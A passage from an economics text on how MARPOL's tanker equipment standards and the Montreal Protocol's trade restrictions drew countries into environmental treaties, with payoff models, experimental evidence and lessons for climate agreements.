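States that agreed to MARPOL's text did not have to ratify it. The convention would take effect one year after at least 15 states had joined and their merchant fleets together made up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and together they had less than 1 percent of the world's fleet.

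Like the minimum participation rules described earlier, this threshold protected the countries that joined first. But it was based on ships, and the states with the most ships disliked the rule. A country with long beaches but few tankers could do almost nothing to help meet the threshold. Ports, which are the basis of Barrett's argument, did not count towards it.

Part of the delay came from MARPOL's rules on chemicals, which some governments could not yet meet for technical reasons. The 1978 agreement let them join under the oil rules first and gave them three more years for the chemical rules.

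After a series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977, mostly in or near American waters, the United States asked the IMO in May 1977 to consider stricter rules. Delegates from 61 states met in February 1978 and adopted them. A month later, the *Amoco Cadiz* lost 223,000 tons of oil off Brittany. By October 1982 enough states had ratified the treaty for it to enter into force on 2 October 1983.

By the end of 2003, the treaty's parties had about 97 percent of the world's tonnage, according to OSPAR's *North Sea Manual on Maritime Pollution Offences*. Almost nobody joined for several years and then almost everybody did, as one would expect if there had been a tipping point. But removing the chemicals obstacle, American pressure or a shocking oil spill could have produced the same pattern, and all of these came within about a year of each other.

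### How one port's rule affects the next

In Barrett's explanation, as Narita and Wagner restate it, tanker owners gain more from installing the equipment as more ports comply with the agreement. Once the group of participating countries reaches a critical size, this encourages others to join.

If one country admits only tankers with segregated ballast, an owner who often trades there has a reason to pay for the tanks, but most owners can go elsewhere. When a second country adopts the rule, the same tanks give access to both countries at no extra cost, and a ship without them becomes harder to hire out or sell. More owners then order ships with the tanks, so the next government to consider the rule can adopt it without running short of tankers or paying much more for freight. Governments with large fleets may change their minds too, because owners who have already paid for the tanks want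 their competitors to pay too.

The tanks become more valuable, which can produce a tipping point even if they don't become cheaper, as the technology in the previous section did.

A tanker also needs a port at each end of its voyage. Suppose oil moves at random between loading and unloading ports. If a tenth of the ports at each end require the tanks, a ship without them can serve 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the routes. If half require them, it can serve only a quarter. Suppose also that losing every route would cost an owner $100,000 a voyage, and losing some would cost a proportionate amount. Tanks that cost $26,500 a voyage are then worth having once a ship without them would lose 26.5 percent of its routes, which happens when about one port in seven requires them. The $100,000 is invented, but the example shows how port requirements could change what owners build long before most countries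 had adopted the rule.

Article 5 of MARPOL requires parties to apply the treaty's rules to ships from non-party countries as necessary to ensure "that no more favourable treatment is given to such ships". An owner therefore gains nothing by moving a tanker to a non-party's register if the tanker still has to call at parties' ports. Port inspectors can stop a seriously deficient ship from leaving until it can sail without posing an unreasonable threat to the sea. The article also allows for parties refusing entry to foreign ships, but does not require them to do so.

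This access rule applies to the ship, so a country's whole fleet can comply even if the country never joins. The Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025) counts 176 members of the IMO. Nearly all non-members are landlocked countries that are poor or tiny. The exception is Taiwan, which has a large maritime industry but cannot join because China regards it as a renegade province. A Taiwanese tanker still needs the equipment to trade freely with the ports of MARPOL's parties.

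Since outsiders get no exemption, a flag state has less to lose by joining. It also gains certificates that other parties must accept, and inspectors may normally check only the certificate unless they have clear grounds to doubt it. A non-party's ship has no such certificate, so it may face longer inspections. The certificates become more useful to a shipping state as more port states join the treaty.

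Barrett (2008), in *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties*, says network effects helped transform ocean shipping, and gives separate ballast tanks and double hulls as examples. In a passage on electric cars, Barrett adds that a technical standard automatically restricts trade, and that this restriction is easy to administer and is legal if it does not discriminate. This applies well to tankers, because a port inspector only has to check whether a ship has the right tanks, and can apply the same requirement to every ship, including those of the inspector's own country. A carbon tariff is harder to administer, because officials have to work out how much carbon dioxide making an import released, which can differ between two identical products.

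### Equipment that inspectors can see

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) offers an explanation that does not need a tipping point. It compares how well tanker owners obeyed the equipment rules with how well operators obeyed the discharge limits. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period and gave the industry strong financial reasons to cheat. Compliance with the equipment rules was "dramatically higher", so Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules worked.

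A captain can break a discharge limit on any voyage, usually with nobody watching. An owner decides whether to install separate ballast tanks once, when ordering the ship, and cannot hide the decision from the shipyard or inspectors. Mitchell emphasizes that the equipment rules prevented violations, whereas the discharge limits could only deter them. The equipment rules also cost governments little because they used inspections that already took place. A port could detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which hurt the owner immediately because a detained tanker earns nothing.

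The comparison is persuasive because so much else was the same. But it explains why owners complied, while Barrett is mainly trying to explain why countries joined. The two explanations also depend on each other. Barrett's feedback requires visible equipment, because a port can refuse ships only for something its inspectors can check. Visible equipment would have achieved much less if owners could have escaped the rule by registering their ships elsewhere, so Mitchell's explanation depends on the clause on non-parties. It does not require that each country that joins makes the next more willing to do so.

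Making violations visible was probably not enough by itself. Inspectors in loading ports could check whether a tanker had exceeded the limit on total discharge for its voyage, yet discharge limits still worked much less well than the equipment rules. To enforce the limits, an oil-exporting country had to take the trouble to prosecute a captain for polluting other countries' water. Any port on a tanker's route could check its equipment, so the port authorities most concerned about pollution could act without waiting for the flag state or the exporter.

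Szepes cites estimates that the oil released by ships fell from 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to 450,000 by 2007, and credits MARPOL with the reduction. These figures are rough. IMO reproduces an estimate of only 1.5 million tons from ships in 1979, which would mean that pollution rose while owners were installing the new equipment. The later fall is large enough that it is probably real, but these totals don't show how much of it came from the ballast tanks rather than crude oil washing, more careful crews or fewer accidents.

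### American market power

A third explanation is that the United States bought too much oil for shipowners to ignore, and it could regulate its own ports without waiting for a treaty. The US Coast Guard assessed the environmental impact of requiring segregated ballast on new foreign tankers above 70,000 tonnes that carried oil to or from American ports. That threshold matches the one set in 1973, so the proposal probably came before the lower limits of 1978.

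Congress then passed the Port and Tanker Safety Act of 1978. The US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (February 1981) gave guidance on enforcing that law's requirements for segregated ballast and crude oil washing more than two and a half years before MARPOL took effect. An owner who ordered a tanker in 1980 and wanted to trade with America therefore had a good reason to include segregated ballast tanks, whatever other governments did about the treaty.

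The IMO history supports both this explanation and Barrett's. It reports that the United States and some other countries had made clear they would push through legislation to make the 1978 rules mandatory, which helped persuade other maritime nations to ratify because they wanted to keep their shipowners competitive. One country's port rule did make others more willing to join, as Barrett's feedback requires, but the first country was the United States, and a small importer making the same threat might not have persuaded anyone.

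The United States took a similar approach after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. A double hull puts a second wall between the cargo and the sea, so a collision or grounding is less likely to spill oil. The United States had failed to get double bottoms into MARPOL in 1973. This time it acted first, and the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required double hulls on tankers calling at American ports. Governments added double hulls to MARPOL 19 months later, in March 1992 (Maritime Reporter, 1992).

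Several other governments disagreed with the Americans and argued for a different design, with a horizontal deck halfway up the cargo tanks, which reduces how much oil escapes when the hull is damaged. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*, the IMO accepted this design as an alternative, and only the United States dissented. But ships with this design could not use American ports, whereas double-hulled ships could go anywhere, so the strictest large market had more influence on what owners would build than the majority at the IMO.

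America kept importing oil by sea after it required double hulls. The National Academies' *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that the country's oil imports by water rose by 19 percent from 1990 to 1994. This is weak evidence about the cost of the rule, because the law phased out existing single-hulled ships over many years, but it suggests that shipowners were unwilling to abandon the American market.

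Barrett's theory in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* assumes that there is no hegemon, a state willing and able to force others to protect a shared environment. The tanker case does not quite fit this assumption. The United States could not force other governments to ratify, but it could make their shipowners' vessels much less useful, which had nearly the same effect.

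### Separating the explanations

American power and a tipping point are compatible explanations, because the United States may have been a tipping set by itself, or nearly one, in Heal and Kunreuther's terms. They predict different outcomes if the United States later dropped its rule. Owners who had complied only for the sake of American ports would go back to cheaper ships, but if there was a tipping point, owners would keep the tanks because they still needed them everywhere else.

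The costs suggest that a small importer would gain almost nothing by dropping the segregated ballast rule if every other port required it, though nobody has tested this. The importer could save at most about 4 cents a barrel, and only if somebody built tankers without segregated ballast tanks to serve it. Few owners would want those ships because they could not unload anywhere else. For an importer as large as the United States, special ships might be worth building, but the country would be accepting more oil pollution on its own coasts to save a few cents a barrel.

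The standard therefore looks stable once almost everyone has adopted it. A coordination game also requires that general non-adoption could have lasted, and the evidence for that is less clear. The first years after 1973 seem to fit. But the United States might have introduced its port rule whatever other countries did, since the rule cost little and protected American beaches. In that case, non-adoption was never really an equilibrium, and the world was not stuck waiting for a critical number of countries to adopt the standard.

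Shipping records could help to settle this. MARPOL was not in force until October 1983, so a historian could compare new tankers from before then that traded with America with those that never did. If the tankers that never traded with America also had segregated ballast by 1981, their owners must have been responding to something other than American inspectors, perhaps the expectation that the treaty would soon apply. The order in which countries ratified would also help. On Barrett's account, a shipping state should have joined sooner if more of its trade went to countries that had already joined. If American power was decisive, the share of its trade that went to the United States should predict when it joined better than the share that went to existing members.

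On present evidence, Barrett's feedback among shipowners is hard to doubt, because a tanker that can enter more ports is worth more. The evidence for feedback among governments is mostly the IMO's remark about competitiveness. That feedback is plausible, but the case does not show that a group of mid-sized countries could have started the process without a very large buyer.

A common worry about technology standards is that countries get stuck with an old technology when a better one appears. Barrett fairly replies that a succession of technology agreements has protected the oceans from oil. But the double hull was an easy next step for tankers. Owners could use the space between the two hulls for clean ballast, so it added to the first standard instead of making it useless. Governments also acted only after a large oil spill and an American law. A new technology that was incompatible with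 the old one would be a harder test of whether countries can switch.

### When large buyers accept outsiders

The tankers that evade sanctions on Russian and Iranian oil show how an access rule can fail. Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By 2025 several hundred tankers, many of them old, were carrying oil outside the Western system of finance and insurance. Owners used shell companies to hide their identities and moved their ships between permissive registers. China and India, the largest buyers of Russian crude, had not joined the sanctions.

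In the earlier example, ships without ballast tanks lost three-quarters of their routes once half the ports at each end had closed to them. That example assumed that oil moved at random between ports, which is not true of sanctioned oil. A tanker needs only one exporter that will load it and one buyer that will let it unload, and it can then travel between them for years. The effect of an access rule can therefore depend less on the share of ports that take part than on whether the remaining ports form a complete route with enough trade on it.

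Staying outside can also become less expensive as more ports close, because an exporter that loses some of its customers has to offer the rest a discount and may have to pay more to the shipowners still willing to carry its oil. A discount of $5 a barrel on a cargo of 100,000 tons is worth about $3.65 million to the buyer and whoever shares in it, while segregated ballast on the same voyage cost about $26,500. Ports could enforce the ballast rule partly because nobody stood to make much money by helping owners avoid it.

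Sanctions are also much harder to comply with than a ballast standard. An owner could satisfy the ballast rule by buying equipment and then trade with everyone, but no equipment would make a Russian exporter's oil acceptable in Europe. MARPOL was never meant to shut a major oil exporter out of the market, so we can learn little from its record about how an access rule would hold up against a country with no acceptable way to comply.

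Yet most of these tankers still have the equipment. A ship that was twenty years old in 2025 was built in 2005, long after segregated ballast and double hulls had become standard for new tankers of any size. Its owner may have poor insurance, neglect repairs and switch off the ship's tracking signal, but has no reason to remove the ballast tanks. This supports Mitchell's point about preventing violations at the shipyard, since the tanks stay in place even when the ship's operators avoid inspection.

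These owners mostly bought second-hand ships that others had ordered for the ordinary market, so they never had to decide whether to pay for the tanks. The standard would be better tested if trade outside the sanctions grew large enough and lasted long enough for owners to order new ships just for that trade. They could then leave out whatever the willing ports did not require. China, India and Russia do not enforce the sanctions, but all three are parties to MARPOL, so for now the ports at both ends of the main routes must still require segregated ballast.

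## Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

A port that requires ballast tanks applies the same rule to every ship, including ships from countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts access more harshly by requiring its members to stop trading certain goods with countries that have not joined.

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could drift up and destroy this ozone. Companies used these cheap, stable chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that nobody had yet seen any environmental damage when governments began to negotiate. They signed a framework convention without specific limits in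 Vienna in 1985 and added the Protocol two years later.

The Protocol originally required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by 1999. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had later deadlines but the same final goal. By September 1999, 170 states had joined.

Each member must limit both its production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that closed a CFC factory and imported the same amount instead would not reduce its consumption. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits this double limit with reducing trade leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries that do not restrict it. But the limits do not apply to countries outside the treaty,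 which could still make CFCs or build refrigerators that contain them. Article 4 deals with those countries.

### What Article 4 bans

Article 4 of the original 1987 Montreal Protocol covered four kinds of trade with non-parties.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule agreed in 1987 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban within a year of the treaty taking effect | Ban from January 1990 |
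| Exports of the chemicals | Ban for developing countries from 1993 | Ban for all parties from 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them | List of products within three years, then a ban | List adopted in June 1991 |
| Imports of products made with them | Decision within five years on whether a ban was feasible | No ban |

The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties hurts countries that make CFCs for sale abroad, while the ban on exporting CFCs to non-parties hurts countries that have no CFC factory and need to buy them. The export ban began three years later, so countries that only bought CFCs had more time to decide whether to join.

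The third ban covers much more of a country's trade, because even a country with no chemical industry might export refrigerators. UNEP's *Annex D* (1991) includes car air conditioners, refrigerators, freezers, non-medical spray cans, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. Parties that objected to the list did not have to apply it. According to British treaty records, FCDO (1993), Singapore was still studying whether it could control everything on the list. In the meantime, it agreed to ban only spray cans and cooling equipment other than household refrigerators and freezers.

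The fourth ban would have covered goods made using CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but a circuit board might contain no trace of the solvent used to clean it. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties concluded that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing the question. They never adopted the ban, and Barrett adds that it fortunately proved unnecessary. A carbon tariff would face the same difficulty, because inspecting a product doesn't reveal how much carbon was emitted in making it.

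Article 4 also discourages parties from selling the technology for making the chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and forbids new subsidies, loans or insurance for exporting factories to them. Without these rules, a government could have restricted a chemical company at home and then helped it move its plant to one of those countries.

The current version, in UNEP's *Article 4*, exempts a non-party if a meeting of the parties decides that it is obeying all the controls and has submitted the data to prove it. The exemption makes the ban easier to defend as a response to free riding, because a government can keep its trade by doing what the treaty requires without signing. It also leaves a country little reason to comply without joining, since it would carry the same burdens without a vote.

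The current text also defines non-parties separately for each chemical, so a state that has joined the Protocol but not a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added. Governments can therefore threaten trade restrictions each time they extend the treaty, as they did with the Kigali Amendment, which covers a newer group of refrigerants.

### When a trade ban is worth imposing

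The earlier ten-country example assumed that closing ports did not hurt the countries that closed them. A trade ban usually hurts both sides. In the model from *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, each member loses the gains from trade with every outsider, and each outsider loses the gains from trade with every member.

Suppose that each lost trading partner costs a country 1. As before, acting costs 10 and gives every country 3.5.

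| Others who have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 15 |
| 7 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 20.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 25 | 22.5 |

A country that joins alone now loses 15.5 instead of 6.5, because it cuts itself off from nine trading partners. The tipping point rises from 6.5 to 7.75, but the two stable outcomes are the same as with closed ports. If everyone joins, all ten countries still trade freely.

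In general, if each lost partner costs *g*, the tipping point is

*k* = (*N* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/(2*g*).

Barrett and Dannenberg derive the same formula for tariffs when outsiders are free to retaliate. The second term shrinks as trade becomes more valuable, but the first does not, so the tipping point is always more than half the number of other countries, however painful the ban. A country that has no idea what the others will do, and treats each as equally likely to join or stay out, is therefore safer staying out. A mutual trade ban cannot make joining the safest choice, whereas a tougher rule on port access could if closing ports cost the members nothing.

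Barrett first modelled trade sanctions in a treaty of this kind in 1997. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, the trade ban creates the tipping point and a minimum level of participation gets countries past it. The Protocol was to take effect once at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This was a better threshold than MARPOL's, which counted merchant fleets even though the pressure on owners came from ports. The value of trading with the Protocol's members depends largely on the size of their markets, and consumption is a fair measure of market size.

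### Why members would carry out the threat

The discussion so far has assumed that the ban is automatic. In practice, members have to be willing to impose it on a country that has already refused to join, and by then it may only hurt the members themselves. In the example, six members facing four outsiders would each lose 4 in trade. If the ban brought the members nothing in return, they would prefer to keep trading, and the outsiders would know this.

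Trade leakage changes this calculation. Suppose that members lose a fifth of what they achieve because production moves to outsiders, and that a trade ban prevents this loss. Five members would each recover 3.5 by imposing the ban but lose 5 in trade, so they would not impose it. Six members would each recover 4.2 and lose 4, so they would. As more countries join, members have more to protect and fewer trading partners to lose.

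If leakage were only 5 percent, members would not impose the trade ban until there were nine of them. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible mainly because governments worried about leakage. Leakage makes it harder for a few countries to act alone, because others undo part of their work, but it also gives a larger group its reason to punish countries that stay out.

Even a credible trade ban may not bring in more members. If leakage is one-fifth, six members would be willing to impose a ban, but the tipping point is 7.75 members, so the four outsiders would rather lose trade with the members than join. A treaty that took effect with six members could therefore leave the world divided into two trading blocs. The minimum participation has to be high enough that members are willing to impose the ban and outsiders prefer joining to losing the trade.

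Real countries also differ more than these ten do. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied embargoes numerically in a model with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much pollution harms them. Depending on the assumptions, the threat of an embargo was sometimes unnecessary, sometimes ineffective and sometimes counterproductive. In other cases an embargo would have held a worldwide agreement together, but members would not have wanted to impose it. Payments between members could make the threat credible in some of those cases. Leakage therefore gives members a motive to impose a ban, but the motive may not be strong enough.

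If the threat of trade restrictions is credible and large enough, every country joins and none is left to punish. Barrett says that parties have not had to impose Montreal's restrictions because the threat was sufficient. This simplifies the history somewhat, since the import ban became binding in January 1990, when many states had not yet joined. But most of those states made no CFCs, so the first ban had little effect on them, and the bans that would have hurt them came later.

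The absence of punishments makes the theory hard to test, because trade would be undisturbed whether the threat worked perfectly or was never needed. The best-documented case of pressure involves Russia, which was already a member. When it threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other parties threatened to restrict its trade. Barrett describes this threat as more implicit than explicit, but says it worked. Russia also received extra time to phase out CFCs, however, and DeSombre reports suggestions that Russian factories supplied much of the black market. The pressure seems to have kept Russia in the system, but only with some leniency.

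### Joining the treaty and doing what it requires

Russia's case shows why Barrett separates joining a treaty from supplying the public good, which here means giving up CFCs. With trade sanctions, joining resembles a coordination game, but giving up CFCs still resembles a prisoners' dilemma.

Trade restrictions against non-parties do not by themselves stop members from cheating. If all ten countries have joined and are acting, a country that left would save 6.5 but lose 9 in trade, so it is better off staying. A member that quietly did nothing would also save 6.5, but it would keep all its trade.

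Members can punish a country that breaks the treaty's rules in the same way as one that leaves the treaty. Barrett argues that this makes compliance easier to enforce than participation. The worst a member can credibly do is behave as if it had never joined. If the others are willing and able to impose a punishment severe enough to deter that, they can deter smaller violations with smaller punishments, which cost them less to impose. The Protocol did not initially specify its procedure for non-compliance, and the threat against Russia served that purpose.

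Barrett's argument applies to violations that other governments can see and attribute. It applies less well when a government does not know what its own companies are doing, or when violations are too small or well hidden for anyone to prove.

The size of the trade loss also limits how much a treaty can demand. In the example, a country that leaves loses 9 in trade, so it will stay only if the net cost of doing its part is less than 9. If members agreed on a stricter rule with a net cost of 10, each would prefer to leave, but a weaker rule could keep everyone in. Barrett expects free riding to take this form in treaties negotiated by consensus, with every state joining but doing too little.

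The Protocol's members started with a 50 percent cut and later moved to a complete phase-out. This was possible partly because an unusual rule lets a two-thirds majority speed up the timetable for chemicals already on the list. Such an adjustment binds all parties after six months, even those that voted against it, so a country that disliked a faster phase-out had to accept it or give up its membership and the trade that came with it. Adding new chemicals required a formal amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. DeSombre counts 136 states that had ratified the 1990 amendments by September 1999 and 99 that had ratified those of 1992, compared with 170 for the Protocol itself.

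### An experiment on linking trade to a public good

Trade is an attractive means of pressure because countries already manage to cooperate on it. A trade agreement among ten countries consists of 45 bilateral relationships. If one country raises its tariffs against another, the other can respond in kind without hurting the remaining eight. Countries have no such targeted way to respond to one that pollutes. Barrett and Dannenberg asked whether linking trade to pollution helps, or only puts trade cooperation at risk.

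In their model, members of a linked agreement supply the public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on non-members, who retaliate. Their experiment put 600 students at two German universities into groups of five. Each player handed in a red or a black card. Each red card handed in gave every player in the group 2 tokens, while a black card gave 5 tokens only to the player who handed it in. The students saw only cards and payoffs, with no mention of trade or public goods.

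In the unlinked game, everyone also received the full gains from trade, whatever they played. In the linked game, players gained from trade only with those who had chosen the same color. Trade with each of them earned a player 3 tokens in the "High" version and 1 in the "Low" version. The linked payoffs in each round were as follows.

| Others who play red | Low: red | Low: black | High: red | High: black |
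|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 22 | 13 |

A player does better with red only if all four others play it in the Low version, or at least three in the High version. If all members of a group that links play black, the group earns nothing from the public good but keeps its trade. If they split between red and black, the group loses part of its trade as well.

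Every group played the unlinked game for five rounds, then voted four times on which game to play, with five rounds after each vote. Under the "Unilateral" rule, one vote for linking made everybody play the linked game, but players could still choose either card. Under the "Multilateral" rule, linking needed three votes in High and four in Low, and those who had voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds. The Multilateral rule imitates a treaty that takes effect only with enough members and then binds them.

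| Version | Groups that tried linking, of 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, High | 19 | 15 coordinated and 4 failed |
| Multilateral, High | 19 | Almost all coordinated |
| Unilateral, Low | 20 | Fewer than half coordinated |
| Multilateral, Low | 15 | All 15 coordinated |

Groups that could link unilaterally did so sooner than the multilateral groups. In the Low version, all the unilateral groups linked at the first vote, but they then earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round, down from 11.3 before linking. Only 8 of the 20 multilateral groups linked at that vote, and those eight earned the maximum of 14. More multilateral groups linked later.

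In 15 of the 18 cases where a unilateral group failed to coordinate, the failure lasted, and the group either kept playing the linked game badly or gave up on it. Multilateral groups that had not linked at first lost time but could still try later, because they had not already failed. This difference is a good reason for governments to wait for enough signatures before starting a trade ban.

The binding commitment seems to have mattered more than the vote. In two other versions, a group needed the same majority to link, but players who had voted for it could still play black afterwards. These groups did no better than the unilateral ones. Players may learn from a vote what the others intend, but the commitment assured them that at least three or four red cards would be played.

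Like the multilateral version, the Montreal Protocol has a threshold and binding obligations, so the experiment supports that part of its design. The experiment provides less evidence on whether governments will carry out a threat, because the players' trade losses were automatic. The model also leaves out leakage and treats all players as identical. Barrett and Dannenberg expect leakage to give real countries a stronger reason to link the issues, which would make the prospects for Montreal better than the experiment suggests.

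### Did the substitutes for CFCs become cheaper with use?

Article 4 restricts trade in CFCs between parties and non-parties, which makes joining the protocol more attractive as more countries join. If the network effect among CFC substitutes had been strong enough, the trade ban might have been unnecessary.

The substitutes were not ready when governments signed the treaty, although DeSombre notes that people often assume they were. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and started again only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year an industry association said that satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. By 1988, AT&T and DuPont were announcing competitively priced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

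The treaty helped by guaranteeing a market for CFC substitutes. Many cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so no company would have developed them without customers who had to buy them. Each large country that joined added customers, which made research more worthwhile and gave the next country more alternatives. This feedback between countries is similar to the American switch to unleaded petrol, which made the change easier for others.

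In the early years, the substitutes were not cheap enough to replace ozone-depleting chemicals without government help. The United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990. By 1995 the tax on the most common CFCs was $5.35 a pound, and many of these chemicals cost three times what they would have without it. Governments do not usually need to tax an old technology this heavily when everybody already prefers the new one.

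Smuggling is even clearer evidence that some garages did better with CFCs while almost everyone around them was switching to substitutes. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value smuggled. The industry estimated that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. Most of the smuggled CFCs went to garages that recharged car air conditioners. Converting a car to a substitute cost between $200 and $800, so a garage with illegal CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister.

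Once manufacturers had redesigned their air conditioners, however, buyers of new ones had no reason to choose a model that needed an expensive and increasingly scarce gas. DeSombre therefore expected the black market to fade as old cars left the road. The network effect was slow because it depended on people replacing their equipment. Until they did, reducing use of the old gas depended mainly on the access rule and domestic taxes.

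### Other reasons the treaty succeeded

The ozone layer was an unusually favorable case for cooperation. Barrett points out that ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and that replacing the chemicals cost relatively little. Some rich countries may have gained from acting whatever the others did. The United States restricted some uses of CFCs before any international rule existed, which is consistent with this.

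This would explain why the largest users started, but not why almost every other country followed. A small country's CFCs make little difference to its own cancer rate, so it has the usual reason to leave the effort to others. Still, high benefits in a few large countries would have made it much easier for the trade ban to work. In the ten-country example, eight countries have to take a risk together before the rest follow. If several would act anyway, the ban needs to bring in only a few more to reach that tipping point.

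Chemical companies also stood to gain. The firms that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created demand for these as it closed the market for CFCs. DeSombre adds that American producers expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. DuPont and the main industry association called for international controls during the negotiations.

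This support was partly connected to the treaty itself. DuPont resumed its research because it expected regulation, and the resulting products gave it a reason to want the rules enforced everywhere. Trade restrictions probably strengthened that interest, because they stopped factories outside the treaty from selling cheap CFCs to the same customers. But the original American pressure for domestic rules came before Article 4 and did not depend on it.

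Developing countries received money as well as threats of trade restrictions. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, about $135 million a year. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. The import ban was already in force when they joined, so the threat alone had apparently not been enough to persuade the two largest developing countries.

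Barrett argues that such payments cannot solve an enforcement problem on their own, because somebody then has to make the rich countries pay, and the dilemma moves from cutting emissions to contributing to the fund. He also thinks the payments made the sanctions fair. Punishing a country that benefits from protecting the ozone layer and refuses to help is easier to justify than punishing one that cares little about the problem and cannot afford the cost.

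The trade ban and the fund can make each other cheaper. Suppose one of the ten countries gains only 0.5 from its own action instead of 3.5. If the others have all joined, it would lose 9.5 overall by acting and 9 in trade by staying out, so it stays out. Without the ban, the others would have to pay it more than 9.5 to join. With the ban, they need to pay only a little more than 0.5. A modest fund could therefore have a large effect without being the main thing that held the treaty together.

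Statistical analysis of the order in which countries joined can help separate these explanations. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, Narita's co-author, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt, because of the trade restriction. Such feedback among governments is hard to establish for oil tankers. It was also difficult to isolate here because the import ban, the creation of the fund and worsening news about the ozone layer all came within a few years, and any of them could have made countries join at about the same time.

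Wagner's result supports Barrett's mechanism, but it does not settle whether countries were in a coordination game. More members can make joining more attractive without making it worthwhile, as in the first example, where each closed port reduced an abstainer's payoff by only 0.5. The result also does not show that every country would have stayed out if a few had not joined first. That bad equilibrium may never have been likely, because the United States stood to gain so much. The trade ban may have been decisive for countries deciding whether to follow, but much less important for those that joined first.

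### Cheating by companies in member countries

The ban reduced leakage to outsiders, but production could still move between members with different deadlines. DeSombre reports that companies from rich countries set up joint ventures in developing countries, where they could legally keep making ozone-depleting chemicals. Some of that output may have returned to rich countries illegally. Smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled, or declare that a shipment was only passing through a port and then leave it there. Jerry Mahlman, an American government scientist, warned that cheating of only 10 percent could keep CFC levels in the upper atmosphere from falling.

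A more serious case came to light in 2018, when scientists monitoring the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Later measurements showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

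Article 4 did not prevent this because China was a party, and the ban on insulation boards applies only to those from non-parties. A Chinese foam factory that broke the rules therefore did not automatically lose its foreign customers. It also saved money by using an older, cheaper gas. Decades after the rest of the industry had begun to switch, the substitutes were still not everyone's preferred choice for this use.

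After the discovery, China did not leave the treaty or defend a right to produce CFC-11, and emissions fell within a few years. Its government may have feared trade measures, but embarrassment and its earlier investment in the phase-out are also plausible reasons. Other governments could not apply pressure until someone noticed the violation, which took about six years.

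## Attempts to use the same method against climate change

CFCs also trap heat, so the Montreal Protocol slowed climate change while it protected the ozone layer. Barrett cites a 2007 study which estimated that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as governments had planned under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol set a limit on each rich country's total emissions but gave countries little reason to join or comply. The United States did not join. Canada joined, then declared that it would not meet its limit. Russia's limit was too loose to require any cuts, and China had no limit.

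In the 2000s Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz suggested backing a new climate treaty with trade restrictions. Barrett doubted that these could enforce a limit on a whole economy's emissions. Such a limit is expensive to meet, so enforcing it would require severe penalties, which governments are least willing to impose. A punished country may also dispute how much it should have cut. The United States could object that measuring cuts from 1990 favored Europe, and China could object that rich countries had emitted most of the carbon dioxide. Either might retaliate with its own trade restrictions.

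### Separate treaties for separate industries

In 2008, Barrett proposed a set of smaller treaties, each covering one industry or one gas, instead of a single all-inclusive treaty. Governments can enforce an all-inclusive treaty only as well as they can enforce the part that is hardest to enforce. If the treaties were separate, the failure of one on forests would not harm one on steel.

Each industry treaty would set the same standard for rich and poor countries. Rich members would pay poor members' extra costs, and members would import only goods made to the standard. Barrett expected governments to enforce the import restriction, because an industry that has paid to meet a standard wants protection from foreign competitors that have not. Countries would also find it harder to call the rule unfair if it applied to everyone and the poorest did not have to pay for it.

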